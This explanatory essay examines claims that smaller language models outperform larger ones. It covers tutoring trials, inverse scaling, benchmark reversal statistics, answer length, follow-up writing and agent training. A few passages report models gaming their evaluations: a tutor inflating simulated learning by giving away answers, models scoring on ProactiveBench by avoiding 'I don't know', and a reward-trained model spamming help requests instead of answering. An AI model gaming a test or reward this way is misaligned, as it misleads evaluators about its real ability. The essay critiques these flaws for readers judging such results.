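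Simulated learning is a doubtful substitute for real learning, though. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues retested their simulated student on the same problem with the tutor's messages still visible, so a tutor could raise the result by stating the answer. Macina, Kapur and Sachan used a stricter test, in which the student attempts a new version of the problem and sees only its own earlier messages. Even then, a tutor trained without a penalty for giving away solutions gave them away in 61% of conversations, and its simulated students improved just as much. Their training also discouraged tutors from gradually withdrawing help and assigning independent work, because the benefits would come only after the conversation ended.

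Experiments with students show that a language model can help them solve problems without helping them learn. Apostolakis and colleagues describe a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version designed as a tutor largely removed this harm. Both versions used GPT-4, so its benchmark scores couldn't have predicted the difference between them. In another trial, an AI tutor roughly doubled what students learned in a university physics course. The designers of both tutors supplied verified solutions, which made the model's own ability to solve problems less important.

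No randomised trial seems to have given students models of different strength and compared what they learned. The closest recent work, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), describes a trial in British secondary schools that randomly assigned students to written hints or to live tutoring from either a human or LearnLM under human supervision. It tested only one model, and LearnLM received an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer. A trial of stronger and weaker models would need to test students later without the chatbot, because the practice results in the GPT-4 trial were misleading about whether the chatbot helped students learn.

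## When smaller models beat larger ones

In the tutoring tests, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math scored well below the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the lighter Gemini 3.6 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at serving bank customers. When models come from the same family, however, the larger one seldom does clearly worse. Most of the reported reversals have more to do with training, the wording of the test or the choice of problems than with size.

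### Inverse scaling

Inverse scaling means that performance falls as models get larger. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) published 11 tasks that show this pattern, collected through a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the causes the contest identified: strong expectations from the training text, unwanted imitation of that text, and distractors that lead the model to do an easier task than the one it was given.

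Suppose a model has to copy the sentence "A stitch in time saves ten" exactly. A small model that has never learned the proverb copies the sentence correctly. A larger model that has learned it writes "nine" instead of "ten". An even larger model may have learned the proverb and also recognize that the task is to copy.

Accuracy on a task can fall as models grow and then rise again at larger sizes, which gives a U-shaped curve. Wei and colleagues (2023) found many such curves when they tested a wider range of models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that sought tasks on which larger models do worse. Giving the model one worked example, or having it reason in writing, also fixed some of the failures. A decline from small to medium-sized models is therefore poor evidence that still larger ones will do worse. Because the contest looked for reversals, its results don't show how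 often they happen on ordinary tests.

### How often the larger model loses

Saxena and colleagues compared larger and smaller models that accept images as well as text. They gave 29,386 questions from standard benchmarks to 19 models in four families, then compared every pair of models within a family on each category with at least 20 questions. The larger model scored higher in 74.8% of the 10,434 comparisons. The other 25.2% were ties or wins for the smaller model.

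For each comparison, they calculated

net lead = (questions only the smaller model got right) − (questions only the larger model got right)

and counted a reversal if the net lead was at least five questions. In a category of jigsaw puzzles, for example, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was the only one of the pair to get 45 of the 150 questions right, and the 30-billion version was the only one to get another 9 right. The smaller model's net lead is 36 questions, or 24 percentage points. Two equally good models would almost never split their 54 disagreements so unevenly.

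Many of the reversals are much less convincing. On questions about the geography of Oceania, a small Gemma 3 model beat a larger one by 14 questions to 9. If the two were equally good, the smaller one would still get a lead that large about a fifth of the time. With more than 10,000 comparisons, chance will produce many such leads, so Saxena and colleagues also corrected for the number of comparisons.

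| | Smaller model ahead | Larger model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Net lead of at least five questions | 375 (3.6%) | 5,000 (47.9%) |
| Statistically significant after the correction | 16 | 2,478 |

Reversals were even rarer when the models differed most in size. In the three families with more than two sizes, the smallest model had a net lead of at least five questions over the largest in only 9 of 666 comparisons.

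The few strong reversals still matter to anyone who needs the skills tested. The jigsaw result doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. But a 32-billion model that uses all of its parameters also scored 22 points lower than the 4-billion one. In the Molmo 2 family, the smaller of two models scored 21 points higher in the same category. Saxena and colleagues can't say why, since models in one family may also differ in their training data and in the component that processes images.

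Letting the models reason in writing removed many of the reversals. The smaller model's median net lead fell from eight questions to zero, although 96 of the 375 cases still met the five-question threshold. Part of this drop came from the smaller model getting worse, as it lost accuracy in 251 of the cases. Some of the drop was also to be expected, because the cases were picked for a large lead and part of each lead was luck.

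These figures come from freely downloadable models answering static questions, so they don't show how often smaller models beat larger ones in conversations or agentic work. However, larger models also outperformed smaller ones in several of the conversational tests described earlier.

### Long answers

Hakim (2026) argues in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that when a smaller model beats a larger one, the larger model could often have solved the problem but went wrong by writing too much. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five static benchmarks, including GSM8K and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU. Models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than 5 points on 115 of the problems (7.7%), with an average gap of 28.4 points. The larger models led by more than 5 points on 715 problems.

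Hakim then gave seven of the models the 115 problems again, with different instructions. In one version, the models had to be brief, using fewer than 50 words and only the essential steps for mathematics, and the letter and one sentence of explanation for multiple-choice questions. In another, they had to give only the answer.

| Instruction | Three small models | Four large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
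| None | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Be brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

Telling the large models to be brief cut their median answer from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy by 26 points, but they still trailed the small models on average. They moved ahead only on the GSM8K and MMLU problems, which make up 24 of the 115. On yes-or-no questions about a passage of text, brevity didn't narrow the gap.

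Hakim's explanation is that each unnecessary step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has an 82% chance of completing ten extra steps without a mistake. Hakim suggests that large models learn to write at length in post-training because human raters tend to prefer thorough answers. Gema and colleagues (2025), cited by Saxena and colleagues, provide some independent support for the idea that more writing can hurt. They constructed tasks on which reasoning models become less accurate the longer they reason.

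### Problems chosen because they reverse

The 28-point gap is weak evidence that large models are really worse at these problems, because Hakim selected the problems for having such a gap. The small models do better on all 115, which Hakim takes as a sign of systematic failure, but the selection would have excluded any problem where they didn't.

A hypothetical example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose ten small models each have a 65% chance of solving any given problem and four large models each have an 85% chance, so the large models' chance of success is 20 points higher on every problem. By chance, two or three of the large models will still fail some problems that most of the small ones solve. The small models will be more than 5 points ahead on about 12% of the problems, and their average lead on those problems will be about 22 points.

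Real models tend to fail on the same hard problems, so these figures aren't an estimate for Hakim's data. But they show that a large average gap on a small share of problems can appear even if the larger models are better at everything. Hakim's statistical tests can't rule this out because they use the same 115 selected problems.

The small number of large models makes this issue worse. Hakim refers to 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters, but the published list has only four, all versions of Llama, and one of those is a base model without post-training. With so few, two unusual mistakes can make an ordinary problem count as a reversal.

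Selection also makes the remedy look more effective than it is. Any change to a prompt's wording will change some answers, and because the large models had got most of these problems wrong, a change was more likely to correct an answer than to spoil it. The large models averaged 78.7% on the problems where size helped, so their scores on these problems could rise a long way back toward that level. Hakim also chose large models with especially big losses for the second experiment, and acknowledges that the reduction in the gap is therefore an upper bound.

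The brief version of the multiple-choice prompt also asked for a letter, while the original gave only the question and the word "Answer". The marking script counted an answer as wrong if it found no letter, so some of the 26-point gain could come from answers that were easier to mark. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the script had read 98.5% correctly, but the few it misread would tend to be on the problems where large models scored worst.

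A fairer test would use half of the models to find the problems and the other half to measure the gap. It would also include a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for brevity, and try the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems. Brevity might hurt performance there, since written reasoning helped GPT-4o so much on MMLU-Pro. If a large model does surprisingly badly on a simple task, a buyer can easily ask for shorter answers and see whether the results improve.

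### Writing the user's next message

Some researchers blame poor interactive performance on training that focuses on single answers. If they are right, making a model larger might improve its answers without improving skills that depend on what happens next in the conversation. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* by having models write the user's side of a conversation.

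A chat model reads a conversation as one long text in which special markers show who is speaking. The model normally stops at the end of its answer, but in this test the researchers added the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model write the user's next message. A second language model judged whether that message was a genuine follow-up, meaning one that responds to something specific in the conversation. Its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

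In one case, two Qwen3.5 models both answered a GPQA chemistry question correctly. When they wrote as the user, the 9-billion-parameter model questioned whether the answer accounted for the reaction conditions, while the 27-billion-parameter model repeated the original question word for word.

GPQA Diamond accuracy in the Qwen3.5 family rises from 23.6% for the smallest model to 86.1% for the largest. The table shows how often each model wrote a genuine follow-up to its answers on that benchmark, with GSM8K accuracy for comparison. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. At 0, the model always picks the most probable next word.

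| Parameters (billions) | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-ups, temperature 0 | Follow-ups, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 89.5% | 13.1% | 19.7% |
| 27 | 95.8% | 1.5% | 35.9% |
| 35 | 95.8% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| 122 | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 397 | 96.8% | 0.5% | 12.1% |

At temperature 0, nearly all the follow-up rates are close to zero. At temperature 1 they are higher but show no clear trend with size. The rank correlation between size and follow-up rate is about −0.2 here, 0 for GSM8K questions and 0.3 for a test of following instructions. With eight models, none of these is distinguishable from zero. The results are evidence that this behaviour doesn't improve with size, but they don't show that larger models are worse at it.

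These results also fit Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which each ability has to be developed separately. Developers have little reason to train a model to write the user's messages, and this skill didn't keep up with benchmark scores.

It's much less clear that the follow-up rate is related to usefulness. In real use, a person writes the user's messages. A model could be excellent at asking for missing facts and still repeat the question when it has to write as the user, because it has rarely or never been trained to do that. Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that the low rates may reflect features of the training data, such as a large share of single-exchange conversations. The failures also differ by model family. Qwen3.5 models mostly repeat the question, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly repeat the answer, which looks more like a habit from training than a lack of understanding.

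The best evidence that the test measures something relevant comes from an experiment in which Shekkizhar and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model to be a better partner in long conversations, without training it to write users' messages. One training method raised its follow-up rate on GPQA Diamond from 2% to 46% but cut its GSM8K accuracy from 63% to 40%. Another raised the follow-up rate to 9% and slightly improved GSM8K accuracy. Nobody measured whether either version helped people more than the original.

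There is reason to doubt that a model's follow-up rate predicts how often people using it succeed. When Gong and colleagues improved models' scores on static tests of inferring other people's thoughts, the models did no better with simulated users on ChatBench. The Qwen3.5 family would be a good place to test whether the follow-up rate predicts success. If it does, it would be worth buyers' attention.

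### Asking the user for help

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested a more obviously useful skill, recognising that a question can't be answered yet and asking for help. In one kind of task, blocks hide an object and the model has to say what is behind them. It can name an object, say it doesn't know, or ask the user to move the blocks. If it asks, it gets a new picture and another turn. Other tasks use blurred photographs, unfinished sketches or unhelpful camera angles.

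LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, reached the right answer in 24.8% of the tasks, compared with 13.0% for the newer LLaVA-OneVision, with 72 billion. The older model also asked for help about three times as often.

The older model scored no better than choosing at random, although the result looks like a reversal in the skill that interactive use requires. A check by De Min and colleagues suggests why some weak models do well. They replaced the sensible requests with useless ones from other tasks, such as asking to rewind the video when the picture was a sketch. Three models that had seldom asked for help then did so even less. The three that had asked most often kept choosing the useless requests, and one of them increased its requests from 37% to 49% of its choices.

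Models like these apparently just tended not to answer "I don't know". De Min and colleagues didn't include LLaVA-1.5 in this check, but the same explanation probably applies to it.

The two LLaVA models switched order when they had to answer in their own words. The larger one made a valid request in only 4.8% of its answers and the smaller one in 2.1%, so neither was good at asking for help. The multiple-choice version had favored models that tended to pick requests, whether or not they understood what they needed to see.

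Training made far more difference than size. De Min and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for a valid request and 0 for anything else. Its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 38.6%, higher than any of the 22 models tested without this training, including OpenAI's o4-mini at 34.0%. It also improved on types of task it hadn't been trained on. But when a request earned as much as a right answer, the model made about 15 requests per task and rarely answered.

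### Size within a recipe and across recipes

A small model with the right training can also beat much larger general models at long agentic tasks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba, built AgentFounder-30B to research questions on the web. They started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and added a stage of training on about 300 billion tokens of text between pretraining and post-training. Much of this text consisted of artificial examples of agents planning searches, choosing among next steps and combining their findings. They then fine-tuned the model on records of agents at work.

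The table compares it with two ordinary Qwen3 models and two much larger models from other developers. BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find on the web.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 30 | 0.5% | 35.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 2.3% | 45.6% | 20.0% |
| AgentFounder-30B | 30 | 39.9% | 72.8% | 31.5% |
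| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 30.0% | 63.1% | 29.8% |
| Kimi K2 | about 1,000 | 14.1% | 57.3% | 18.1% |

The two Qwen3 models come from the same developer and generation, and the larger one did better on all nine benchmarks for which Su and colleagues report both scores. AgentFounder-30B is the same size as the smaller Qwen3 model, but it beat the larger one on all nine. Size helped when the training was similar, but the difference in training mattered more than a nearly eightfold difference in size.

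Su and colleagues also separated the effect of the extra stage from the effect of the fine-tuning by giving the base model the same fine-tuning without the extra stage.

| 30-billion-parameter model | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3 | 0.5% | 35.9% | 13.2% |
| Fine-tuned as an agent | 28.6% | 71.8% | 27.0% |
| Extra stage, then the same fine-tuning | 39.9% | 72.8% | 31.5% |

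Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. The extra stage added 11 points on BrowseComp but one point on GAIA, which is a single question out of the 103 the team used. With two other sets of fine-tuning data, the extra stage again raised scores on every benchmark in the comparison, by 1 to 14 points.

The comparison with other developers' models is less reliable, because many of those scores come from the developers themselves or from other papers, and the models may have been tested with different tools. AgentFounder-30B also trailed DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, 43.3% to 49.2%. But differences in testing can't easily explain its lead of almost 38 points over Qwen3 235B on BrowseComp.

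Parameter count therefore predicts performance reasonably well within one generation of a model family, but poorly across developers or generations. Gemini 3.6 Flash's win as a bank agent and the smaller Qwen2.5's win as a tutor probably also owe more to training than to size.

### Judging a claimed reversal

Anyone who reads that a small model has beaten a large one can check a few things before concluding that size was the cause:

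- Do the models come from the same generation and the same training recipe? If the smaller one is newer or had special training for the task, the result says little about size.
- Did both models have the same instructions, tools, reasoning setting and limit on the length of their answers? A reversal that disappears when the tester rewords the prompt or accepts answers in another format may be a fault in the test.
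- Were there enough trials? If two models each score about 70%, a five-point gap needs roughly 650 questions before it is clearly more than chance, or about half as many if their results on individual questions correlate at 0.5. On the 97 banking tasks, two models with success rates near 40% could differ by almost 14 points through luck alone.
- Did anyone choose the problems, or the pair of models, after seeing the results? If so, the gap needs confirming on new problems. It also helps to know how many comparisons the researchers made to find this one.
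- Could a model earn a high score without the skill that the test is meant to measure, for example by never admitting that it doesn't know?

A buyer choosing between two products can skip the question about training, because whether better training explains the smaller model's win doesn't affect the choice. The other questions still apply, and the most useful new problems for testing the models are the buyer's own.
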